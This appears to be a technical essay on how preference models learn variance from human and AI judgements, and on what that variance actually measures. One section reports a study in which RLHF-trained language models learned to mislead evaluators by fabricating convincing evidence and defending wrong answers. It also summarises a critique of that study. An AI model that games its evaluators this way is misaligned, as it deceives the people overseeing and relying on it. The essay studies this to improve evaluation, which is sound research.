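Adding the labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark with known answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, a broader benchmark. Chen and colleagues suspect that label errors on tasks without known answers caused the drop. Their detailed results fit this explanation poorly, because most of the drop came from RewardBench's reasoning category, where accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4%. That category consists of mathematics and coding, the subjects in which they had checked the labels.

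On RewardBench, the calibration error of the model's confidence in the three quality classes fell from 10.6% to 5.2% after training with the labels. Measuring this error comes closer to testing absolute quality than testing win probabilities does. However, GPT-4o supplied many of the training labels and helped verify the test labels, so some mistakes it made in both would be scored as correct.

Numerical ratings give more detail than three classes. A scale from 0 to 4 has four boundaries, so if the steps are equal, each response has four pass rates and only two unknowns. The two spare pass rates can test whether the normal distribution fits.

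Ratings are especially useful alongside comparisons of the same responses. HelpSteer2-Preference, one of the datasets Fang and colleagues used, adds comparisons to NVIDIA's earlier ratings. In the two-domain example, if the two responses' average ratings differ by 1 point in both domains, the hard domain is noisier. If they differ by only a quarter of a point in the hard domain, the responses there are closer in quality.

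This inference holds only if one point on the scale represents the same difference in quality in both domains. But raters may spread their ratings over the whole scale in every domain, like a teacher who grades on a curve. A domain whose responses are very similar in quality would then appear to have large quality gaps.

The ends of the scale can also hide variance. Suppose evaluations of an excellent response have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, but the scale stops at 4. If raters record every higher evaluation as a 4, the standard deviation of the ratings is only 0.58, even before rounding. A domain with many excellent responses can therefore look easier to judge than it is.

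Ratings also vary for reasons that don't affect comparisons. If one rater gives two responses a 4 and a 3, and a stricter rater gives them a 3 and a 2, the raters agree about which response is better but differ by a point on each. Anchor labels from people have the same problem. A model that uses one standard deviation per response for both ratings and comparisons, and treats the errors in a comparison as independent, can't fit both correctly.

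### Comparisons between different prompts

A judge could also compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, which links the prompts' scales directly. Suppose a good and a poor response in the easy domain have means of 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the hard domain, the means are either 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of 2, or 0.625 and 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

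| Comparison | If the hard domain is noisy | If its responses are close |
|---|---|---|
| Better hard response beats worse hard response | 64% | 64% |
| Good easy response beats better hard response | 50% | 70% |
| Good easy response beats worse hard response | 69% | 81% |
| Poor easy response beats better hard response | 31% | 19% |

Changing the free offset cannot remove this difference. Raising both means in the last column by 0.375 would bring the second row to 50%, but the poor easy response would then beat the better hard response only 8% of the time instead of 31%.

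Comparing responses to different prompts should also produce more accurate labels, which is why Sun and colleagues recommend it. They assume that a judge picks the better response with probability sigmoid(β × quality gap), where β is the judge's ability. When one language model writes both responses to a prompt, their quality is often similar. If β times the standard deviation of quality within a prompt is 1, only 67.5% of labels are correct, compared with 77.8% if it is 2. Pairing responses to different prompts increases the average gap. They prove that this cannot lower average label accuracy if quality within each prompt has a symmetric distribution with one peak and wider gaps improve accuracy at a diminishing rate.

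Their experiments support this reasoning. With 40,000 comparisons, comparing responses to different prompts produced better preference models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were close in quality.

But the judge in these experiments was an existing preference model with simulated noise. It can compare a joke with a recipe by subtracting one score from the other, including their offsets, and it uses the same β as for two jokes. The experiments also tested each new preference model by having it choose the best of 500 responses to a single prompt. That test depends only on the order of scores within a prompt, so it cannot show whether scores became more comparable across prompts.

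People may find it much harder to compare responses across domains. They would need a common question, such as which response served its user better, and they may answer it by comparing each response with what is normal for its prompt. If they do, the average response would get the same score in every domain, even if it was excellent in one and useless in another. Comparing a poem with a proof may also add noise that is absent when judges compare poems with poems or proofs with proofs. The calculation in the table assumes there is no such extra noise.

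### Learning more about the evaluators

Collecting more votes on a pair only makes the estimate of its win rate more precise. If the same people judge the pair again, whether they repeat their choices shows how much of the noise comes from lasting differences between people and how much from inconsistency. The overall size of the noise is still not fixed, because multiplying the quality gap and both parts of the noise by 4 would leave every choice the same.

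How developers process repeated votes can also hide the noise. Fang and colleagues discard pairs with evenly split votes. With four independent votes per pair and no votes for a tie, this rule would remove about 32% of the hard domain's pairs and 3% of the easy domain's. Among the remaining hard pairs, the better response's average share of the vote would be 71% instead of 64%. In one of their four datasets, the ten voters are preference models, so split votes show disagreement between models, not people.

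In the model of Liu and colleagues, where the noise depends on the annotator, a person with characteristics a prefers the first response with probability

sigmoid(k(a) · (r1 − r2)),

where r1 and r2 are the responses' qualities and k(a) is the annotator's reliability, which is higher when there is less noise. The method alternates between improving the estimates of quality and improving the estimates of reliability. Reliability can be negative for annotators who tend to choose the worse response.

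Comparisons show only how reliable annotators are relative to one another, so the method sets the overall scale by assuming that one part of k(a) is known. This assumption also rules out a solution with every sign reversed, which would fit equally well but treat reliable annotators as perverse. Researchers can specify the known part correctly in a simulation, but with real annotators they have to choose it, so the unit depends on their choice.

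A similar approach could fix the scale of a domain if developers knew how reliable some of its evaluators were. Suppose specialists prefer the better response in the hard domain 92% of the time and other evaluators prefer it 64% of the time. If developers know that the specialists' standard deviation is 0.5, the gap in quality between the two responses must be 1 and the other evaluators' standard deviation must be 2. But specialists may also be noisier in hard domains than in easy ones, so developers would need separate evidence of their reliability in each domain.

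### Audits against known answers

All the methods so far measure quality as evaluators perceive it. Suppose everyone overrates fluent but incorrect legal advice by 2 points. Anchor labels, ratings and comparisons between prompts would all include the extra 2 points, and this shared error would not widen the spread of evaluations. Adding evaluators who make the same mistake would only increase confidence in the wrong score.

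An audit can reveal this kind of systematic error. Developers independently establish which responses are correct, show the responses to evaluators without revealing the answers, and record how often the evaluators choose the correct one.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish systematic error from noise, but repeated votes on the same pairs can. If evaluators choose correctly 59% of the time, each judgment may be noisy, with a 59% chance of being right on every pair. Three independent evaluators would then all agree on only 27% of pairs. Or all three may agree on every pair but be wrong about 41% of them. A larger variance would describe the first case correctly. In the second case, a model trained on the votes would learn little variance and confidently favour the wrong responses.

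When noise is the only source of error, an audit can also fix the scale. If a correct answer is worth 1 unit more than an incorrect one, an accuracy of 77% implies that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96, and an accuracy of 59% implies one of 3.1. This calculation requires correctness to be worth the same amount in every domain. However, a wrong medical dose reduces the value of a response more than a wrong trivia answer does, even though both are equally easy to mark as wrong.

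Developers can audit preference models in the same way. Chen and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of their model without quality labels. The larger one was more accurate on competition mathematics (75.9% against 70.1%) and on a broad set of academic questions (73.4% against 65.2%). On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose only from 56.3% to 58.6%. These results show where preference models fail, but not whether the people who supply comparisons fail there too.

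Known answers are scarcest in domains that are hard to evaluate, largely because the lack of them makes many domains hard to evaluate. Developers have less need for a preference model where they can check answers directly.

Some audits are still possible in hard domains. Experts can write difficult questions and keep the answers secret, as they did for GPQA. Developers can also insert errors into a contract or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. But evaluators may notice an inserted error more easily than a natural one, the outcome of a lawsuit depends on much more than the quality of the legal advice, and a short story has no correct answer. Developers would have to extend results from the questions they can audit to those they can't, even though a question with a definite answer is probably easier to judge than an open-ended one in the same field.

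## What does a learned variance respond to besides evaluation difficulty?

Anchor labels or ratings can determine the size of a learned variance, but they don't show what caused it. Training raises the variance when labels contradict the order of the mean scores in ways the network can't predict from the text. Hard evaluations can produce such labels, but so can easy evaluations by people who want different things, and some of the worst evaluations don't produce any.

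Four different problems can lie behind a contested or wrong label:

| Problem | Typical labels | Effect on the learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or uncertain judgement | Evaluators contradict each other and sometimes themselves | Raises it |
| Disagreement about what is good | Evaluators contradict each other, but each is consistent | Raises it |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Few or no labels on similar responses | Unpredictable |
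| Systematic error | Evaluators agree on the worse response | Lowers it |

A learned variance is high when judgement is careless or uncertain, as a measure of evaluation difficulty should be. However, it is also high when raters disagree, and it does not capture systematic error, which a measure of evaluation difficulty should.

### Careless and uncertain judgement

When evaluators can't tell which response is better, some guess wrong, and the learned variance rises as intended. Carelessness also raises it, sometimes on comparisons that are easy to judge.

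Careless evaluation can raise a learned variance, and the increase is largest when the better response is most obvious. Suppose evaluators click at random on 10% of comparisons and otherwise judge each response with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two responses differ in quality by 3, random clicking lowers the better one's win rate from almost 100% to 95%. If they differ by 0.5, the win rate falls only from 76% to 73%. A mean-and-variance model with the correct means can match these win rates by raising the standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.29 for the first pair and 0.57 for the second.

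Removing a few bad annotators probably wouldn't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset with a random baseline for that annotator. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline, but inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

### Disagreement about what is good

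People can read two responses carefully, understand both perfectly and still disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset on which annotators had disagreed. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

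| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
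| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The three labellers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), so small differences in the table mean little. But errors account for a minority of contested pairs in both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

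One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one response of 356 words and another of 53. Neither is hard to evaluate, but readers who want a quick answer and readers who want a list of considerations will choose differently. The model should learn a high variance here, even though more careful evaluation would not reduce it.

In practice, learned variances detect disagreement only weakly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. To rank the pairs, they combined the gap between the means with the two standard deviations for the mean-and-variance models, and used only the size of the score gap for Bradley-Terry.

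| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on wins and losses | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded preferences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | 0.65 |

The version trained on wins and losses uses the loss function that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. It also picked the preferred response only 53% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 66% for the graded version.

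The graded version is trained on whether annotators thought a response was significantly better, slightly better or tied. It treats a perceived difference below 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as significant. With these cut-offs, the grades provide information that the choice of winner alone doesn't. In the earlier two-domain example, a better response that wins 64% of the time could have a quality gap of 1 with noise of 2, or a gap of 0.25 with noise of 0.5. Evaluators would report a significant preference, in either direction, on 62% of comparisons in the first case and only 5% in the second. Like anchor labels, this works only if "significantly better" means the same difference in quality in every domain. The grades also don't show whether strong opposing preferences come from bad judgement or from different tastes.

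The choice of training data can make annotator disagreement the main thing a learned variance responds to. Fang and colleagues trained their mean-and-variance models on four datasets that they selected because annotators disagreed. If the causes of that disagreement resemble those in the table, much of the variance such models learn reflects taste.

### Separating disagreement from low conviction

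A single mean and variance can't show whether people disagree or are unsure. Suppose half of users value a response at 2 and the other half at −2, each with a personal standard deviation of 0.5. The evaluations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.25. If every user instead valued the response at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.06, the mean and variance would be the same.

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two cases by giving the preference model several output layers, called experts. Each expert predicts a mean and standard deviation for a response. Differences between the experts' means should represent conflicting tastes, and the standard deviations should represent low-conviction judgements caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise. *PRISM* calls low conviction "epistemic uncertainty". *RewardUQ* uses that term for uncertainty caused by limited data, which is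 different because more data would not make a hesitant evaluator more certain.

Training has two stages. In the first, all the experts learn from the same comparisons with equal weights. An expert that predicts means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2 gives the first response a win probability of about

sigmoid((m1 − m2) / √(1 + (π/8)(s1² + s2²))).

A large standard deviation brings this probability closer to 50%. It also makes the expert's means respond less to the label, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap contains the factor 1/√(1 + (π/8)(s1² + s2²)). Each expert can therefore specialise in comparisons that it predicts well and learn little from the rest. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a small network, the router, learns how much weight to give each expert for a given prompt.

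Zhou and colleagues tested whether the experts separated conflicting tastes on RPR, a synthetic dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two criteria that favour different responses. For one request to paint a mountain range, one response is better at using symbols and the other at evoking emotion through colour. The experts split into two groups, and preferences were strongly negatively correlated between them. On HelpSteer2, where the criteria conflict less, the experts' preferences were positively correlated. Some experts were most accurate on humour and storytelling and others on rigour and factual accuracy, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

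The experts' means can therefore capture some disagreement, but their variances reflect more than low conviction. Zhou and colleagues prove that an expert's variance, like the learned variances described earlier, rises whenever a label contradicts the order of its means, whatever the reason. In their example, an evaluator prefers a funny but risky joke to a safe but boring one, and the safety expert's variance rises. The evaluator may have been entirely sure of the choice and cared more about humour than safety.

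The labels also can't determine how much of the noise is shared hesitation and how much is conflicting tastes. The likelihood of each comparison depends only on the experts' weighted average win probability. Two equally weighted experts that both predict 64% fit a comparison exactly as well as one that predicts 92% and another that predicts 36%, even though the first pair describes shared hesitation and the second describes conflicting tastes. Only the network's structure and what it learns from other comparisons can favor one pair over the other.

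Knowing who gave each label would help, because a person with a settled taste should make similar choices across many pairs, but Jha notes that few preference datasets keep several annotators' individual labels. Recording the criterion also helps, because a model given the criterion doesn't have to treat a reversal in preference as noise. On RPR, a Bradley-Terry model trained without the criteria picked the right response 66% of the time, compared with 83% for Zhou and colleagues' model, which used the criteria to train its router.

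### Mixing two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues show most directly that a learned variance can rise without any response becoming harder to judge. They used Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, in which raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. A preference model trained on both halves together doesn't receive the criterion that the rater used.

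They trained distributional models on each half and on both together, then calculated what share of the variation in evaluations comes from the mean scores rather than the learned variances.

| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

For the mean-and-variance model, a share of 0.89 means that the average learned variance is 12% as large as the variance of the mean scores. This ratio is 30% for harmlessness and 89% for the combined data. The raters and their labels were the same in each case, and only the mixture of criteria changed.

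Part of the drop may come from the means instead of the variances. An effective answer to a dangerous request should score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so training on both criteria pulls its mean towards the middle. If this happens to many responses, their means move closer together and explain less of the variation, even if the learned variances stay the same. The absolute values also depend on the shape of the distribution, since the categorical model gives 0.63 where the mean-and-variance model gives 0.89. Both models show a drop, so its direction is more reliable than the absolute values.

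A preference model for a general assistant can easily face the same problem. If an "advice" dataset combines ratings for accuracy with ratings for kindness, the model would learn a high variance for advice even if raters applied both criteria perfectly. Separating the criteria would remove this variance, but collecting better judgements under the same instructions would not.

### Reversed labels and the overlap measure

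Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model by swapping the winner and loser in different shares of the training pairs. They trained a new model for each share and measured its average uncertainty. Uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed, then fell. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a Bayesian ensemble did not show this pattern.

This fall in uncertainty should be expected from a model of label noise. Reversing every label leaves the labels as consistent as they were before, so the model confidently learns the wrong order. Its uncertainty reflects how often labels contradict each other, not how often they are wrong.

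This test uses the overlap described earlier as its measure of uncertainty, and that overlap can be low even when the standard deviations are large. For example, two responses with standard deviations of 2 and means 10 apart have an overlap of only 0.04.

The overlap is therefore a reasonable guide to how clearly a model separates two responses, but a poor guide to evaluation difficulty. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In the two-domain example, the easy pair has an overlap of 0.61, and the hard pair has an overlap of 0.97 whether its evaluations are noisy or its responses are close in quality.

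It also means that the reversed-label test doesn't show that the learned standard deviations responded to noise. Take an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and give every score a constant standard deviation of 1. If one response originally wins 92% of comparisons, reversing labels changes its score gap and overlap as follows:

| Labels reversed | Win rate | Score gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 2.44 | 0.47 |
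| 25% | 71% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 29% | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 8% | −2.44 | 0.47 |

The overlap rises and falls as it did in the experiment, even though the standard deviation never changes. Reversed labels increase the overlap by bringing the means together. A more informative test would report the standard deviations separately and reverse labels in only one domain, to see whether the standard deviations rise only there.

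### Unfamiliar domains

A preference model should also be uncertain about types of responses that were rare in its training data, but the training loss doesn't ensure that its learned variance will be high for them. The loss adjusts the variance only on training examples, so the variance elsewhere depends on how the network generalises.

A shortage of labels can even lower the variance. If the better response wins 64% of the time and a network is trained on only three labels, all three will agree 31% of the time. Training then pushes the standard deviations down, although three matching labels are weak evidence that evaluators generally agree.

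Sun, Cheng and colleagues nonetheless found higher uncertainty in unfamiliar domains. They trained their model on four general preference datasets and compared its uncertainty on ordinary chat with that on five specialised datasets (two mathematical, one legal, one Chinese and one Japanese). The average overlap, their measure of uncertainty, was lower on chat. The two ensemble methods gave about the same uncertainty on chat as on the specialised datasets, although ensembles are supposed to detect unfamiliar data.

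At least three explanations fit this result. The model may have learned larger standard deviations for unfamiliar text. It may have failed to distinguish good legal answers from bad ones and given them similar means, which would increase the overlap without changing the standard deviations. Or the responses in the specialised datasets may have been closer in quality than those in the chat set. Mathematics, law and chat also differ in how hard they are to judge, so the test can't separate unfamiliarity from evaluation difficulty. Adding mathematics comparisons to the training data would help separate the two, because it should reduce uncertainty caused by a lack of data but not evaluation noise.

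Zhou and colleagues report the predicted standard deviations themselves, which were on average 25% higher on RewardBench, a benchmark their model hadn't trained on, than on HelpSteer2, which it had. This is better evidence that a learned variance can respond to unfamiliar text. But the model was more accurate on RewardBench (92%) than on the HelpSteer2 test set (79%), so the higher variance was a poor indicator of mistakes.

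Sun, Cheng and colleagues' RewardBench results show the opposite failure. On the hard chat prompts, their model picked the right response 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Its average loss was 1.02, whereas predicting a 50% chance for every pair would have given 0.69. The model must therefore have been confident in many of its wrong answers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model did almost the same, with a loss of 1.04.

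Distinguishing ignorance from disagreement matters when developers decide which items need more labels. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested this with an AI judge on ChaosNLI, a dataset that records how annotators split over the logical relation between two sentences. The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its predictions of how people would split were off by three times as much as sampling error could explain. Neither its confidence nor the spread of its predictions tracked these errors.

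Sending experts the items with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty reduced error by 15.0 units, while sending them the items with the most spread-out predictions reduced it by 8.2. Choosing items simply by how many labels they already had worked as well as using epistemic uncertainty, and the advantage over using spread-out predictions disappeared with smaller labelling budgets. The result still supports keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate, because more labels can correct a poor estimate of how people split but won't reduce their disagreement.

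### Errors that evaluators share

Systematic error is the most serious problem with using learned variance to measure difficulty, because a mistake that every evaluator shares lowers the variance instead of raising it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning. They trained small language models of the time and sampled 250 questions for each of two tasks, question answering and programming. In question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, along with its argument for it. For this task, the researchers used two preference models, one trained for the task and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and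 could run their own tests on it. The reward for this task was passing the two simplest tests.

| | Questions, task-specific model | Questions, general model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote less readable programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. On the questions, evaluators also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, though the payment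 scheme discouraged them from reporting uncertainty.

These evaluators were far from unanimous, so a learned variance might still have been high. But a high variance doesn't show which side is right. If every wrong answer were equally persuasive and evaluators judged independently, a majority of three would have approved a wrong answer 37% of the time before training with the task-specific preference model and 72% of the time after it. The variance should follow the same pattern as in the reversed-label test, rising as a wrong answer becomes more persuasive and fools more people, then falling once it fools most of them.

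The programming study contains better evidence of shared error. Evaluators' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the program's correctness. If their mistakes were independent, two evaluators' judgements would correlate at about 0.49², or 0.24. The observed 0.63 means that they tended to accept and reject the same programs for reasons unrelated to correctness. They wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so many of them could accept a program that failed only on unusual inputs.

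Researchers disagree about why the models became misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens, so the language model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The preference models didn't receive the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and made some other changes, including switching to a newer language model, accuracy rose along with the score in the one setting they tested. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation like this is common, and that withholding the story imitated evaluators who don't have time to check a long text.

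The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It bears less on whether evaluators can be fooled, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. In that study, evaluators had the full passage available and still approved many wrong outputs.

Giving evaluators more resources doesn't always help. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. Developers who took greater confidence as a sign of less evaluation noise would conclude that the research had made these questions easier to judge.

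AI judges share errors too. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. If every pair of k judges has an error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

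k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which gives 2.2 for these nine judges.

Using more accurate judges or different kinds of judge may not prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

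*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) observes that annotation teams often treat agreement as a proxy for the truth, partly because they can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Developers can also learn a variance from comparisons without knowing the right answer, but it too can be misleading when annotators agree on a wrong one. If developers used the votes of nine AI judges as soft labels and all nine made the same error, the label would be 100% for the wrong response, and training would lower the variance for comparisons the judges got wrong.

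## If the variance were accurate, how should training use it?

Even if a learned variance is accurate, reflects only evaluation noise and uses the same unit of quality in every domain, the developer still has to decide how to use it. In both the easy and hard domains from earlier, one response is better than the other by 1 unit of quality, but evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the easy domain and 2 in the hard one. A fixed-noise model therefore learns a score gap of 2.46 in the easy domain and 0.57 in the hard one.

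### Penalising noisy responses

A cautious developer might replace each mean score m with m − k·s, where s is the response's standard deviation and k sets the size of the penalty. The developer could instead use a low quantile, such as the value that 90% of a response's evaluations exceed. For a normal distribution, this equals m − k·s with k = 1.28.

Neither option corrects a domain's scale. If every response to a prompt has the same standard deviation s(x), the penalty k·s(x) lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change the optimal policy. With k = 1, true means of 1 and 0 become −1 and −2 in the hard domain and 0.5 and −0.5 in the easy one, so the gap is still 1 in both. If the developer penalises the fixed-noise scores instead, the gaps remain 0.57 in the hard domain and 2.46 in the easy one. Using a low quantile also shifts all the scores for a prompt equally whenever their distributions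 have the same shape and width, even if they aren't normal.

A shared penalty does affect rules that compare scores from different prompts. A filter that blocks scores below 0 would now block both hard-to-judge responses but allow the better easy one. That is a poor result if the variance reflects only evaluation noise, because a response that is hard to judge isn't necessarily bad.

Within a prompt, a penalty favours responses that people evaluate consistently. Responses A and B from earlier had means of 1.0 and 1.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 3. With k = 0.5, their penalised scores are 0.85 and −0.3, so the policy favours A. If B's spread comes only from evaluators' errors, favouring A loses 0.2 units of quality for no benefit. If the spread arises because some users love B and others hate it, the penalty protects the second group. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend risk aversion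 for a similar reason. Mixing ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness gives effective answers to dangerous requests a wide distribution, so scoring by a low quantile penalises those answers.

### Rescaling the scores

A fixed-noise score is quality divided by noise, so multiplying it by the noise converts it back to units of quality. The hard domain has four times the noise of the easy one. Multiplying its score gap by 4 gives 2.27, close to the easy domain's 2.46. (As before, the match isn't exact because the example's errors are normal.) At β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the better response in the hard domain by 9.7 instead of 1.8, compared with 11.7 in the easy domain. Dividing β by 4 for the hard domain would have the same effect.

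A mean-and-variance model with accurate variances doesn't need this correction. For the model to predict a 64% win rate, the gap between its means must be 0.354 times the standard deviation of the difference in errors. That standard deviation is 2.83 in the hard domain, so the gap is 1, the correct value. Multiplying by the noise again would wrongly raise the gap to 4.

Rescaling also multiplies any error in the score. If the preference model estimates each gap from 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√(100·p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate.

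| | Easy domain | Hard domain | Hard domain, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2.46 | 0.57 | 2.27 |
| Standard error | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

Before rescaling, an estimate one standard error too high would lead the policy to multiply the odds in the hard domain by 2.2, and an estimate one standard error too low would lead it to multiply them by 1.4. After rescaling, the factors are 22 and 4.2. The hard domain would need about 500 comparisons to make its rescaled gap as precise as the easy domain's. Rescaling doesn't change the chance that the estimate puts the two responses in the wrong order, but it makes the policy follow a wrong order more strongly.

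### Shrinking uncertain scores

The usual remedy for an imprecise estimate is to move it towards the average. Let f be how far a response's true quality lies above or below the average for its prompt, and suppose f has variance v across responses. The measured score, on the same scale, is f plus an independent error with variance e. If a developer multiplies the score by a weight w, the average squared distance from the truth is

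(1 − w)²·v + w²·e,

which is smallest when w = v/(v + e). *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same kind of estimate by assuming normal quality and normal errors, and *AdaStep* (2026) looks for the best single weight for a group of noisy training signals by the same squared-error criterion.

When v = 1, a score with an error variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with an error variance of 1.5 gets 0.40. If two responses both score 2 above average, the best estimate is 1.82 above average for the one with the smaller error variance and 0.80 for the other.

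The error variance e differs from the learned variance. If the developer averages n independent evaluations with variance s², then e = s²/n. The hard domain has an evaluation variance of 4, so e is still above 1.5 after two evaluations of a response but falls to 0.1 after 40. The developer therefore needs to know how noisy the evaluations are and also how much data the score is based on, which is a matter of epistemic uncertainty.

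Rescaling and shrinking move the hard domain's scores in opposite directions because they serve different goals. Rescaling makes one unit of quality count equally in every domain, while shrinking gives the best guess of a response's quality when the measurement is imprecise. A developer who wants both should rescale before shrinking. If the score errors are then 0.1 in the easy domain and 1.5 in the hard one, a measured quality gap of 1 counts as 0.91 in the easy domain and 0.40 in the hard one.

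Fixed-noise models also give noisy domains smaller gaps, but their mismatch stays the same however much data the developer collects, while the correct weights move closer together. With one evaluation per response and v = 1, the correct weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4, much like the mismatch in the fixed-noise scores. With 40 evaluations per response, they rise to 0.99 and 0.91, so the fixed-noise mismatch is no longer justified.

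Shrinking fits the standard training objective better than a penalty does. That objective is expected quality, so uncertainty about a response matters only through its effect on the response's expected quality, which the shrunken score estimates. Shrinking raises low scores and lowers high ones, whereas a penalty lowers both. Best-of-n picks the same response as before if every response to a prompt has the same weight, but its choice can change if the weights differ. For example, a response that scores 2 above average with an error variance of 1.5 shrinks to 0.80, so it ranks below one that scores 1 above average with an error variance of 0.1, which shrinks to 0.91.

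### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the variance to limit how far the policy π moves from the reference policy π0, without changing the scores. The ordinary KL penalty is the average of β·log(π/π0) over the policy's responses. The paper's version multiplies each response's term by σ², the variance of that response's score, giving the average of β·σ²·log(π/π0).

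If all responses to a prompt have the same variance, this is an ordinary KL penalty with weight β·σ², which is equivalent to dividing the score by σ². The effect is in the same direction as shrinking but can be far larger. The table compares the two for v = 1 and β = 1.

| Error variance | Shrinking multiplies the score by | Weighted KL penalty multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |
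| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Shrinking the score and using a weighted penalty have nearly the same effect when the score is very imprecise. When the score is precise, shrinking leaves it almost unchanged, while the weighted penalty hardly restrains the policy.

If the variance is evaluation noise, the weighted penalty makes differences between domains worse. The variance is 0.25 in the easy domain and 4 in the hard one, so the penalty is 16 times as heavy in the hard domain. Even if the preference model gets both quality gaps right, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 55 in the easy domain and by 1.28 in the hard one.

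Banerjee and colleagues give the optimal policy as π0·exp(score/(β·σ²)), up to normalisation. This is exact only when the responses share one variance. Otherwise, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π = π0 · exp((score − μ)/(β·σ²) − 1),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The difference matters because μ absorbs the prompt's arbitrary offset, which the simpler formula would divide by a different variance for each response. The exact solution also shows that the method penalises noisy responses within a prompt. If two responses have equal scores, equal starting probabilities and variances of 1 and 4, the best policy at β = 1 gives the less noisy one 74% of the time.

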